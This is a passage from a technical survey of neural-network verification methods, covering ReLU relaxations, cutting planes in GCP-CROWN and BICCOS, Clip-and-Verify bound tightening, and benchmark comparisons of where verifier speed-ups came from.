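| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (9 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 182 (1.4 s) | 269 (19 s) | 223 (386 s) | 384 (759 s) | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 292 (2.4 s) | 477 (25 s) | 344 (218 s) | 601 (403 s) | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
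| MNIST, ConvSmall | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5 s) | 242 (23 s) | 436 (55 s) | 746 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 652 (7 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 359 (3 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

On five of the seven networks, the inequalities raised the number of images the linear program verified by more than 70 percent. The gains were small on ConvBig, which was trained for robustness, and on the CIFAR-10 network, which was trained on adversarial examples. Even with the exact inequalities, the linear program verified only about half of the images that could possibly be verified on the smallest network, so a complete verifier would still have to branch.

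The linear programs took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long to solve with the inequalities as without them. One reason is that each inequality can involve every input of its neuron, whereas a big-M inequality contains only y, v and z, so the added rows make the program denser as well as larger. In a search tree, the solver would have to include these rows at every node. It would also have to look for new inequalities after each split, because those from the root remain valid but are no longer as tight as the smaller ranges allow.

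A slowdown of this size would be acceptable on its own, but the linear programs were already slow. On Base, the verifier that solved them used about 1,000 branches and took ten times as long as β-CROWN. If the inequalities doubled the time per node, this verifier would have to finish in about 50 branches to match β-CROWN's time. That may happen on some instances, but on the others it would still be slower.

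A verifier can also use the inequalities without a general solver. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built them into propagation by replacing a neuron's upper line with the inequality that the current solution violates most. Their method verified more images than the plain linear program on six of the seven networks and took less time on all seven, even though their implementation ran on a CPU and processed neurons one at a time.

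### Active sets

De Palma and colleagues brought the inequalities to solvers of the kind that run on GPUs in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021). The dual of the exact relaxation has an exponential number of multipliers, one for each inequality. But a multiplier that equals zero has no effect on the bound. Their solver, called Active Set, stores only a small set of multipliers and treats all the others as zero. It works as follows:

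1. It starts with the multipliers of the big-M relaxation.
2. With these fixed, it finds the values of x and z that minimize the resulting expression.
3. It searches for the inequalities that this point violates most and adds their multipliers to the active set.
4. It adjusts all the active multipliers by gradient steps, then returns to step 2.

Like the other dual methods, Active Set can stop early with a valid bound. In the two-neuron network, the triangle's edges start with all the weight, and the bound is −0.5. Suppose the solver moves a share s of that weight to the new inequalities ReLU(a) ≤ x2 + 1 and ReLU(b) ≤ 1 − x2. The sum of the two ReLUs is then at most

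(1 − s)·(x1 + 2) + s·2,

which can reach 3 − s, so the bound on f is s − 0.5. It becomes positive once more than half of the weight has moved, and it reaches the true minimum when all of it has.

Active Set avoids the linear-programming solver, but it still has to store each inequality. An inequality depends on which of the neuron's inputs receive weight, and this choice can differ from neuron to neuron, even in a convolutional layer, where neurons share their weights. Adding one inequality for every neuron in the first layer of Base would therefore require storing up to 98,304 entries for each node in a batch. The triangle needs only l, u and a slope for each neuron.

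### Relaxing several neurons together

Relaxing each neuron separately cannot represent how two neurons depend on each other. In the earlier example, f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, each neuron has only one input, so the exact inequality is just the triangle's upper edge and the relaxation gets no tighter. At x = 0, it allows the first ReLU to output 0 and the second 0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 although f is always 0. A joint relaxation can require the two outputs to be equal, which proves f ≥ 0.

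One early method of this kind, kPoly, relaxes small groups of neurons in the same layer together. On the seven networks in the table above, it verified 441, 369, 574, 506, 347, 736 and 399 images. That is slightly more than the linear program with exact inequalities on two networks and fewer on five. Its reported average times ranged from 40 seconds to 8 minutes, on different hardware. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, because they tighten different parts of the relaxation.

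PRIMA, a later verifier by Müller and colleagues, approximates the smallest convex region around a group of neurons because computing it exactly takes too long. MN-BaB, by Ferrari and colleagues, uses multi-neuron constraints to guide branch and bound, which makes the verifier complete. Both compute constraints for neurons throughout the network. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) argues that this requires too much computation as networks grow.

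Shmuel and Katz relax only two or three neurons together at a time. They choose them with a score adapted from a branching rule, on the reasoning that a neuron worth splitting is also one whose relaxation is too loose. For the chosen neurons, the verifier writes down combinations of the form

ε_1·(y_1 − r_1·v_1) + ε_2·(y_2 − r_2·v_2) ≤ d,

where each ε is −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them are non-zero, and r is the slope of a line from the single-neuron relaxation. Two neurons give 4 combinations for each choice of lines, three give 20 and four would give 72, which is why the groups stay small.

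To find a valid d for each combination, the verifier then computes a value for every way of fixing the chosen neurons on or off and keeps the weakest. For the two identical ReLUs, all the possible cases give y_2 − y_1 ≤ 0, which is the missing fact. This procedure is a very small branch and bound whose result becomes a linear inequality, so the main search tree doesn't grow.

Shmuel and Katz built this into the SMT-based verifier Marabou and used it only before the first split. They ran 344 robustness queries on six fully connected digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. Marabou solved 202 queries with its usual propagation and 301 with the new method. A variant that applied the same relaxation to nearly all neurons, instead of selected ones, solved only 94 because it usually ran out of time. On one network, however, the variant solved all 36 queries, averaging 6,485 seconds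 each, while the new method solved 29 and plain Marabou solved 10.

About two thirds of the total improvement over plain Marabou came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98. Most of the networks used leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of negative values, and none used only ordinary ReLUs. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with PRIMA and β-CROWN, and a GPU version, to future work. Their results show that a few well-chosen joint constraints can help a CPU verifier, but don't show whether the method would help the fastest verifiers.

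### Which formulations verifiers use

The triangle relaxation is still standard in the fastest verifiers. β-CROWN uses it at every node, and α,β-CROWN overcomes the convex relaxation barrier by splitting neurons and adding general cuts that can link neurons in different layers. Complete verifiers such as MN-BaB use joint relaxations, and a research extension of Marabou implements the partial version.

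The exact single-neuron inequalities have had less direct use. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues published deliberately simple programs to demonstrate them and proposed them as components for larger verifiers. They also suggested using the slower, tighter method in the early layers, where better bounds help every later layer, and propagation in the rest. The triangle relaxation has probably lasted because it needs few numbers per neuron, leaving room on the GPU for more nodes. This works well when a moderate number of splits is enough, but poorly on the instances Anderson and colleagues had in mind.

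## Cutting planes inside bound-propagation verifiers

A verifier can tighten the triangle relaxation by adding cuts, as MILP solvers do. Until 2022, bound propagation could not use cuts that link neurons in several layers, or cuts on the binary variables z, which the triangle relaxation leaves out. Zhang and colleagues removed both limits with GCP-CROWN (general cutting planes). Later methods took cuts from the verifier's own search tree and tightened the bounds l and u at every node.

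### A multiplier for every cut

A cut in GCP-CROWN is a linear inequality

h·v + g·y + q·z ≤ d,

where v stands for the values that enter the ReLUs, y for the values that leave them and z for the binaries, from any mix of layers. Most coefficients in h, g and q are zero. GCP-CROWN gives the cut a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds

β·(h·v + g·y + q·z − d)

to the objective. The bound stays valid for the same reason as with β-CROWN's multipliers for splits. The split v ≤ 0 is just a cut with a single coefficient of 1.

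In the two-neuron network f = 2.5 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), the two ReLUs never add up to more than 2, so ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2 is a valid cut. With its multiplier, the objective becomes

2.5 − 2β − (1 − β)·(ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)).

For β between 0 and 1, the usual backward pass gives a lower bound of β − 0.5. At β = 1, both ReLU terms disappear from the expression and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum. Any β above 0.5 in this range proves the property without branching. The verifier can find one by gradient ascent, which it also uses to optimize the slopes α.

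In a larger network, the pass adds β·g to the weight on y and β·h to the weight on v when it reaches the relevant neuron. A cut can therefore span many layers even though the pass still processes them one at a time.

The binaries need an extra step. Suppose that the pass reaches an unstable neuron with a weight of −C on y, where C is positive, and that the cuts put a total weight w on its z. GCP-CROWN returns to the two big-M inequalities y ≤ u·z and y ≤ v − l·(1 − z). It multiplies the first by C − π and the second by π, and chooses π so that z cancels. The neuron then contributes

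−π·(v − l), with π = (u·C − w)/(u − l).

With w = 0, this is CROWN's upper edge. A negative w favours z = 1 in the minimization and steepens the line until π reaches C, while a positive w favours z = 0 and flattens the line until π reaches 0. Beyond those limits, the minimum is at z = 1 or z = 0, respectively.

GCP-CROWN does not always reach the optimum of the linear program with the same cuts, because this formula sets π for each neuron without regard to the other multipliers. But setting every β to zero gives the bound without cuts, so the best bound with cuts is at least as high.

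For each cutting plane, a MILP solver has to add a row to its linear program, while GCP-CROWN adds one multiplier per node and some extra terms in the backward pass. The GPU can still process a whole batch of nodes together.

### Cuts from CPLEX

GCP-CROWN accepts cuts from any source. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from the commercial solver CPLEX. They say Gurobi usually does better on verification problems, but it could not export its cuts.

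GCP-CROWN runs CPLEX with all branching switched off, so CPLEX generates cuts only at the root. These cuts hold for every input in the box and are therefore valid at every node. The verifier starts one CPLEX process for each rival label, and these processes run on the CPU while the GPU carries out branch and bound. At each round of the search, the verifier collects any new cuts and uses them from then on. If CPLEX finds none, the search is ordinary β-CROWN.

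A MILP solver usually adds several rounds of cuts before it branches. Zhang and colleagues' verifier starts branching at once and its cuts improve as the search runs, so they changed the order in which it processes nodes. When more nodes are open than fit in a batch, it takes those with the highest lower bounds first, because they need few cuts or none, and leaves the hardest until stronger cuts are available. It also starts with the easiest rival label, which gives CPLEX more time on the difficult ones.

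Zhang and colleagues name Gomory cuts and mixed-integer rounding cuts as classical families that need the binary variables, but do not report how many of each CPLEX produced. As an example of mixed-integer rounding, suppose a binary z and a continuous variable s ≥ 0 satisfy z ≤ 0.5 + s. The relaxation allows z = 0.5 with s = 0. But z = 1 requires s ≥ 0.5, so z ≤ 2·s holds for both integer values of z and excludes the fractional point. Gomory cuts apply a similar rounding argument to an equation that the simplex method produces at its fractional optimum.

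Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts that CPLEX generated for the oval21 benchmark. After α-CROWN had proved the easy properties, 39 hard ones remained, each comparing the correct label with one rival label for a single image. CPLEX produced 65,647 cuts for them, about 1,683 per property. Every cut contained at least one binary variable, and 99.5 percent linked variables from several layers.

The cuts raised the average root bound by 0.51, from −2.54, and proved 4 of the 39 properties without branching. Most of the gap to zero remained, so the verifier still relied heavily on branching. But the cuts also apply at every later node, where the bound is closer to zero and a small rise is more likely to finish the proof.

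GCP-CROWN proved 23 of the oval21 properties, eight more than α-CROWN+MIP. It proved 63 properties on cifar10-resnet, five more than the 2021 version of α,β-CROWN. It verified more images than β-CROWN on all seven SDP-FO networks and completed the older oval20 benchmark without a timeout.

### Where CPLEX stops helping

CPLEX has to solve the root linear program before it has a fractional solution to cut off, and on large networks even this takes too long. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* tested GCP-CROWN on cifar100-2024 and tinyimagenet-2024, two competition benchmarks of image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. CPLEX did not finish the root linear program within 200 seconds, so GCP-CROWN received no cuts.

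Slow linear programs, which had limited the general solver as a verifier, also prevented it from supplying cuts for the cifar100-2024 and tinyimagenet-2024 networks. Without cuts, GCP-CROWN does the same search as β-CROWN but takes a few seconds longer because it calls the solver. Both proved 119 properties on cifar100-2024. On tinyimagenet-2024, GCP-CROWN proved 134 and β-CROWN 135.

### Cuts from proved nodes

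BICCOS, the method that paper proposes, obtains cuts without a MILP solver. Once a verifier has proved a node, no counterexample can have that node's combination of ReLU states. BICCOS turns this fact into a cut. Let P be the set of neurons that the node's splits turn on, and N the set that they turn off. The cut is

Σ_{i in P} z_i − Σ_{i in N} z_i ≤ |P| − 1.

For the node's own combination, the left side equals |P|, which violates the inequality. Changing any of these states lowers the left side by at least 1, so every other combination satisfies the inequality.

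In the two-neuron network, the verifier proved the case a ≤ 0. Here P is empty and N contains only a, so the cut is −z_a ≤ −1, which is equivalent to z_a ≥ 1.

A classical cut has to keep every integer solution of the MILP, but this one removes some. The network can receive the input (−1, 0), for which it returns f = 2.5, but this input gives a = −1 and therefore z_a = 0, which the cut excludes. BICCOS can exclude the input because the proof for a ≤ 0 already covers it. The relaxed minimum is then a lower bound on f only over the inputs that the verifier has not yet dealt with, rather than over the whole box, but a positive value still completes the proof.

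The nearest counterpart in integer programming is no-good learning, which records combinations of values that cannot lead to a useful solution. Clause learning in verifiers such as NeuralSAT records the same kind of fact as a logical clause. A clause forces a neuron's state only after the search has fixed all the other neurons in it, whereas a cut can act earlier. For example, if the search has closed a node with neurons 1 and 3 both off, the cut z_1 + z_3 ≥ 1 excludes the relaxed point z_1 = z_3 = 0.4 even at nodes where the search has not yet split on either neuron.

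Adding these cuts required changing GCP-CROWN. Its original formulas assumed that every binary variable z in a cut was still free, so they could give wrong results once a split had fixed one. BICCOS uses a modified backward pass that handles fixed binaries, and all the nodes can share one list of cuts.

### Making the cuts useful

A raw cut from a proved node has no effect on the rest of its own tree, because the remaining nodes already satisfy it. In the two-neuron example, the only node left after the proof of a ≤ 0 is a ≥ 0, where z_a is already 1. For a deeper tree, suppose the verifier splits on neuron 1 and then, with neuron 1 off, on neuron 3, and proves the node with both off. Every remaining node has neuron 1 or neuron 3 on, so it already satisfies the cut z_1 + z_3 ≥ 1.

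BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut, a step called constraint strengthening. A proof often doesn't need all the splits above its node. If it still works without some of them, the cut contains fewer binaries and forbids more combinations, including some in other parts of the tree. BICCOS does this in four steps:

1. It scores each split by how much the lower bound rose when the search introduced it.
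2. It keeps every split with a positive multiplier, since that split contributes to the current bound.
3. Among the others, it drops those with low scores. The cutoff in the experiments was the median score.
4. It bounds the node again with the remaining splits. If the bound is still positive, it adds the shorter cut.

The two-neuron network shows the effect if the verifier splits on b first. Proving the node with b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0 then gives the raw cut z_b − z_a ≤ 0. The proof doesn't need the split on b, because a ≤ 0 alone has a bound of 0.5, so the cut can be shortened to z_a ≥ 1, which also applies where b is off. In a larger network with open nodes where b is off, the shorter cut would fix a as on without a split on a.

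BICCOS also merges pairs of cuts where it can. For example, adding z_1 + z_2 ≤ 1 and z_1 − z_2 ≤ 0 gives 2·z_1 ≤ 1. Since z_1 must be 0 or 1, the rounding argument from integer programming again applies, and z_1 must be 0.

With these cuts, the order in which the verifier processes nodes matters even when the property is true. A node near the root has few splits above it, so it gives a cut with few variables, which can save work in many other parts of the search tree. BICCOS therefore searches the tree level by level.

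Before the main search, BICCOS can also run a multi-tree search, which builds several small trees with different first splits. Cuts from one tree can be useful in another even without strengthening, because the two trees have different splits. After a few rounds, BICCOS keeps the tree it has expanded most often, along with the cuts from all the trees.

In the two-neuron network, a tree that starts with a gives z_a ≥ 1, and one that starts with b gives z_b ≥ 1. Suppose each cut has a multiplier of 2. Then w = −2 and π = 1 for both neurons, so each contributes −(v + 2), and the constant from its cut adds 2 back. The result is

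f ≥ 2.5 − a − b = 2.5 − 2·x1,

with a minimum of 0.5. The verifier has proved the property without ever splitting on both neurons in the same tree. This saves nothing in so small an example, but in a large one a few short cuts could replace many deep nodes.

### How much the inferred cuts add

The table shows how many properties each method proved in the paper's experiments, with all three run on the same machine. The last column gives the most that any method could prove, because attacks found counterexamples to the rest.

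| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval21-2022 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

On oval21-2022, BICCOS also used cuts from CPLEX. With only the cuts it inferred from proved nodes, it proved 22 properties, fewer than GCP-CROWN. Classical cuts from a MILP solver therefore helped more than inferred cuts on this small network. On the two larger benchmarks, CPLEX supplied no cuts, so the inferred cuts account for the whole gain over GCP-CROWN. Multi-tree search lowered the number of properties proved on cifar100-2024 from 125 to 123 and left the number on tinyimagenet-2024 at 140.

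The two kinds of cut can work together. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN verified 47.5 percent of the images, GCP-CROWN 49 percent, and BICCOS with inferred cuts alone 52 percent. The default version of BICCOS, which can combine inferred cuts, CPLEX cuts and multi-tree search, verified 54.5 percent.

The number of nodes usually fell. On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, the average dropped from about 63,800 with β-CROWN to 18,600 with inferred cuts. But on CNN-A-Mix-4 it rose from about 1,600 to 26,600, perhaps partly because BICCOS solved more properties on this network and the additional ones were probably hard.

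Another test separated the quality of the cuts from the speed of the GPU. The experimenters gave the cuts inferred by BICCOS to a MILP solver and compared it with Venus2, which also uses a MILP solver, with its own cuts. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster on all four benchmarks, even though Venus2 also split its problems into several stronger MILPs. This suggests that the cuts would help a general solver too. But a solver could not have had them at the start, because BICCOS had to search part of the tree to find them.

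The extra work makes BICCOS a poor choice for very easy properties. Multi-tree search takes about 2 to 10 seconds, and strengthening adds 3 to 20 seconds on hard instances.

### Tighter bounds at every node

Cuts tighten the relaxation but don't change the bounds l and u, and β-CROWN updates few of these bounds after the root node. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to update them. For one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, it reports 10 seconds per node for a full recalculation and 0.3 seconds for its simplest update.

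The method reuses CROWN's lower and upper bounds on each v, which are linear functions of the inputs. If the lower bound is A·x + c and the verifier splits on v ≤ 0, every input in that node must satisfy A·x + c ≤ 0. The split on a hidden neuron thus gives a linear constraint on the inputs, which the verifier can use to cut away part of the input box.

Zhou and colleagues do this in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one containing all inputs that satisfy the constraint, then evaluates the stored functions over the new box. Complete clipping also uses the constraint directly when bounding a neuron, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

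For example, suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, lie between −1 and 1, and the split is x1 + x2 + 1 ≤ 0. Since x2 is at least −1, x1 can be at most 0, and the same holds for x2. Relaxed clipping therefore reduces both input ranges to [−1, 0]. The upper bound of a second neuron that receives x1 + 2·x2 + 0.5 falls from 3.5 to 0.5, which is still positive, so the neuron remains unstable.

Complete clipping gives the split a multiplier β ≥ 0 and looks for the lowest value of

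|1 − β| + |2 − β| + 0.5 − β,

which is the maximum over the original box of the neuron's input minus β times the split. The minimum is −0.5, at β = 2. The neuron is therefore off throughout this node, and the verifier never has to split it.

The expression changes slope only at β = 1 and β = 2, where one of the absolute values becomes zero. With a single constraint, the verifier can sort such points and find the exact optimum without a linear-programming solver. Zhou and colleagues note that this is the greedy method for the continuous knapsack problem, which fills a limited space starting with the items of highest value per unit. With several constraints, they optimize one multiplier at a time. The resulting bound may be looser than the linear program's optimum, but it is always valid.

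Relaxed clipping applies the same rule as the MILP presolve technique that tightens variable bounds one constraint at a time, but it uses different constraints. In the big-M encoding, each row links a neuron only to the layer before it, whereas CROWN's functions link it directly to the inputs. Complete clipping resembles optimization-based bound tightening, in which a MILP solver minimizes and maximizes each variable with a linear program.

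Zhou and colleagues also tried Gurobi for this job. Even with its dual simplex method limited to 10 iterations, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, while complete clipping on a GPU took 0.0028 seconds. Their average errors were similar, both below 0.001.

### Clipping when the verifier splits inputs

When a verifier splits the input box, it can derive a constraint from the bound on f itself. In the two-neuron network, CROWN's root bound is f ≥ 0.5 − x1. This bound is too weak to prove the property on the whole box, but it does prove it for every input with x1 < 0.5, so the verifier only has to check inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1.

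On this smaller box, a and b both range from −0.5 to 2, and a new backward pass gives

f ≥ 1.7 − 1.6·x1,

which is at least 0.1. Two passes have proved the property with no split at all, where halving the inputs took five nodes. In the full method, the verifier first splits the box and then clips each half with the constraint from their parent, which tends to remove more.

The table compares three benchmarks with few inputs. ACAS Xu contains the collision-avoidance networks, lsnc contains neural controllers with stability properties, and nn4sys contains networks for tasks in computer systems. Each entry gives the total nodes and total time on the properties proved. Relaxed clipping here includes the step of splitting first.

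| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million (115 s) | 66.4 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million (281 s) | 2.6 million (150 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million (1,581 s) | 2.3 million (1,166 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest nodes, but it was the fastest method only on lsnc, where it removed 96 percent of the nodes and saved 27 percent of the time. On ACAS Xu it was slower than relaxed clipping, and on nn4sys it took 80 percent longer than no clipping because it spent more time on each node. Complete clipping took about 1.3 milliseconds per node on nn4sys, compared with about 0.5 for relaxed clipping, but removed only 7 percent more nodes than relaxed clipping did.

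The extra computation helped on harder control problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor within three days. Without clipping, the verifier ran out of time. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours after 2.6 billion nodes, and complete clipping finished in about 22 hours after 1.1 billion. For a version with a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping finished, in about 29 hours.

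### Clipping together with cuts

Complete clipping of every neuron would take too long for image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, so Zhou and colleagues apply it only to neurons that score highly under the BaBSR branching rule. The table shows how many properties each combination proved.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
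| oval21-2022 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping without cuts did better than BICCOS on the two benchmarks with large networks, and worse on oval21-2022, where CPLEX can supply cuts. Combining clipping with BICCOS proved the most properties on all four benchmarks, so the two techniques do not fully overlap.

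The BICCOS column also weakens the earlier result for inferred cuts. In this rerun, BICCOS proved 121 properties on cifar100-2024 and 138 on tinyimagenet-2024, down from 125 and 140. β-CROWN's counts did not change, so BICCOS's lead over it shrank from six properties to two on cifar100-2024 and from five to three on tinyimagenet-2024. Differences this small evidently depend on the machine or the settings.

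Clipping also works beyond ReLU networks, because it needs only linear bounds on each neuron. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a small vision transformer, an image classifier that uses softmax, which is not piecewise linear. Clipping raised the share of verified properties from 59 to 61 percent and cut the average time from 22 seconds to 11. A MILP can only approximate softmax, and the published versions of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS rely on the two states of a ReLU.

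## How much of the speed-up comes from hardware, bounds, cuts and tuning

Specialized verifiers moved bounding to a GPU, computed tighter pre-activation bounds, branched differently and later added cuts. Most published comparisons change more than one of these, so they don't show which one produced the speed-up. Two sets of experiments make it possible to roughly separate the effects. Both use the same 300 properties of three small photograph classifiers, Base, Wide and Deep.

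### The oval20 results

The 300 properties form the oval20 benchmark, with 100 per network and a one-hour limit per property. The table shows some of Zhang and colleagues' results for Base. MIPplanet is an older verifier that leaves the whole search to a MILP solver. BaBSR here is the original version, which runs its own search but solves a linear program at each node. The fourth column is branches divided by time.

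| Verifier | Mean time | Mean branches | Branches per second | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 2,850 s | not given | not given | 68% |
| BaBSR with linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 0.4 | 36% |
| α-CROWN+MIP | 336 s | 8,523 | 25 | 3% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 1,760 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN with MILP cuts | 4.07 s | 2,581 | 634 | 0% |

β-CROWN explored 24 times as many branches as α-CROWN+MIP but processed them 69 times as fast, so its mean time was 2.8 times shorter.

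Timeouts distort this comparison because each one counts as 3,600 seconds. β-CROWN's three timeouts account for 108 seconds of its 118-second mean over 100 properties. The 97 properties it solved took an average of about 10.5 seconds. The same calculation gives α-CROWN+MIP about 235 seconds per solved property, so β-CROWN was about 22 times as fast on the properties each verifier solved.

A few long runs also skew the mean branch counts. At 1,760 branches per second, three one-hour runs would contribute about 190,000 to β-CROWN's mean of 208,018. The rate in the table therefore mostly reflects long runs, which have enough open nodes to fill the GPU.

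The other two networks give a more mixed picture.

| Network | α-CROWN+MIP | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 204 s, 2,030 branches, 0% timeouts | 78 s, 116,913 branches, 2% timeouts | 3.02 s, 2,095 branches, 0% timeouts |
| Deep | 77 s, 1,364 branches, 0% timeouts | 5.69 s, 41 branches, 0% timeouts | 3.87 s, 111 branches, 0% timeouts |

On Wide, the MILP solver settled all 100 properties and β-CROWN settled 98. The MILP solver would have been the better choice for a user who needed every answer and could wait a few minutes.

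On Deep, β-CROWN was faster than the MILP solver because it explored 33 times fewer branches. It processed fewer branches per second, about 7 against 18. With an average of only 41 branches, it had little work to run in parallel, and it probably spent most of its 5.69 seconds starting up and computing the first bounds. The advantage of a smaller tree on this network fits the earlier branching tests, in which a better rule for choosing neurons helped far more on Deep than on the other two networks.

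### What each step contributed on Base

Going down the first table from MIPplanet to GCP-CROWN, the mean time falls by a factor of 700. Three steps make up this factor:

| Step | Time | Branches | Branches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet to α-CROWN+MIP | 8.5 times shorter | unknown | unknown |
| α-CROWN+MIP to β-CROWN | 2.8 times shorter | 24 times more | 69 times higher |
| β-CROWN to GCP-CROWN | 29 times shorter | 81 times fewer | 2.8 times lower |

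The first step keeps a general-purpose solver and improves the pre-activation bounds l and u, but it also changes the computer and the solver version. De Palma and colleagues provide a closer baseline, running Gurobi's MIP solver on the same properties with l and u from interval arithmetic and a simple propagation method. The solver took 2,582 seconds on average, explored 13,929 nodes and timed out on 57 percent of the properties. α-CROWN+MIP, which also uses Gurobi, was 7.7 times as fast. It explored fewer nodes, by a factor of 1.6, and processed them 4.7 times as fast.

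Tighter bounds can raise both factors because they make more neurons stable, which shrinks every linear program. But α-CROWN+MIP also ran on 16 newer processor cores instead of 6, which could account for much of the higher rate. The factor of 1.6 probably understates the effect of the bounds, since the runs that timed out would have explored more nodes if they had continued.

The second step replaces the solver's search with β-CROWN's. Each node takes much less computation, but the search loses the solver's cuts and presolve, and it uses a different branching rule. The factor of 2.8 is the net result of these changes.

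The third step, GCP-CROWN, adds cuts from CPLEX to the β-CROWN search. Most of the 29-fold speed-up comes from the three properties on which β-CROWN timed out. On the other 97 properties, β-CROWN averaged 10.5 seconds and GCP-CROWN at most 4.2, so cuts and any other differences between the two verifiers made GCP-CROWN at least 2.5 times faster there. On Deep, GCP-CROWN was slightly faster than β-CROWN even though it explored more branches.

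Processing branches quickly helps more when the verifier also has cuts. Without cuts, the GPU search was 2.8 times faster than the MILP solver. With cuts, it was 82 times faster, because it explored 3.3 times fewer branches and processed them 25 times as fast. The second comparison is fairer because both verifiers had cuts and pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN, and Zhang and colleagues ran both on the same desktop computer, with 16 processor cores and a GPU.

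No fixed percentage of the 700-fold speed-up can be attributed to the hardware, because a GPU search gets stuck on a few hard properties without cuts, and a MILP solver processes too few nodes even with them.

The relaxation of each ReLU also affects speed. Zhang and colleagues list two GPU verifiers that both use BaBSR branching. One bounds nodes with Lagrangian decomposition on the triangle relaxation, and the other uses Active Set, the solver for the tighter single-neuron inequalities. On Base, the tighter version explored about a sixteenth as many branches, but it processed about 30 per second instead of about 240, so its time fell only from 808 seconds to 382. It was 3 times as fast as the other verifier on Wide and 1.4 times as fast on Deep.

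Zhang and colleagues took many rows in their table from earlier papers, which used other machines and solver versions. These differences can matter a lot, as they do for BaBSR, which the table lists at 2,368 seconds and 0.4 branches per second on Base. When De Palma and colleagues ran a version that solved several linear programs in parallel on six cores, it took 1,352 seconds and processed 5.2 branches per second, a twelvefold increase in rate without moving the linear programs to a GPU.

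### Replacing Gurobi's bounds with GPU bounds

De Palma and colleagues ran the most controlled test of faster bounding. They kept BaBSR's branching rule and changed only the method that bounds each node. One version solved the linear programs with Gurobi on six processor cores, several nodes at a time. The other ran 100 iterations of their dual method on one GPU, in batches of 300 nodes on the Base network and 200 on the other two.

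| Network | Gurobi on six cores | Dual bounds on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 7,014 nodes, 5.2 per second, 25% timeouts | 166,478 nodes, 206 per second, 20% timeouts |
| Wide | 2,737 nodes, 2.2 per second, 17% timeouts | 80,704 nodes, 162 per second, 10% timeouts |
| Deep | 848 nodes, 1.1 per second, 7% timeouts | 18,140 nodes, 88 per second, 3% timeouts |

The GPU version processed nodes 40 to 81 times as fast but explored 21 to 29 times as many, so the mean time fell only by factors of 1.7, 2.5 and 3.8. Some of the extra nodes come from looser bounds, and others from hard properties on which Gurobi ran out of time after a few thousand nodes, while the GPU version kept adding nodes until it finished or reached the limit.

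A single backward pass per node takes even less computation than the 100-iteration method, but it processed only 1.5 to 2.1 times as many nodes per second, with 300 on Base, 242 on Wide and 186 on Deep. Other work at each node, such as updating the bounds l and u, probably took much of the time. The single pass was slower overall than Gurobi on all three networks because its bounds were looser.

The same paper also tests later improvements one at a time, on the same processor and GPU models. Dividing the mean times gives the factor that each change contributed:

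| Change | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi's MIP solver to BaBSR search with Gurobi's linear programs | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Linear programs to dual bounds on a GPU | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| BaBSR branching to FSB | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Tighter pre-activation bounds, computed only at the root | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Automatic choice of the number of iterations | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| All changes together | 8.3 | 10.3 | 174 |

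Multiplying the factors in a column gives the total speed-up, apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of speed counts equally, the move to GPU bounds contributed 24 percent of the total on Base, 39 percent on Wide and 26 percent on Deep, where the branching rule contributed more.

These percentages are the best available estimate of how much of the speed-up came from GPU bounding, but they probably understate the GPU's contribution. FSB has to bound several candidate splits before choosing one, which would take far longer with linear programs. The tighter pre-activation bounds also came from the GPU. Making the changes in a different order would give different factors. The one-hour limit also shortens the slowest runs, which reduces the factors near the top of the table most.

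The row on pre-activation bounds combines the effects of tightening the bounds and computing them less often. On Base, computing tighter bounds after every split reduced the number of nodes from 94,959 to 56,823 and the time from 527 to 385 seconds. Computing them only at the root raised the number of nodes to 97,219 but reduced the time further, to 329 seconds.

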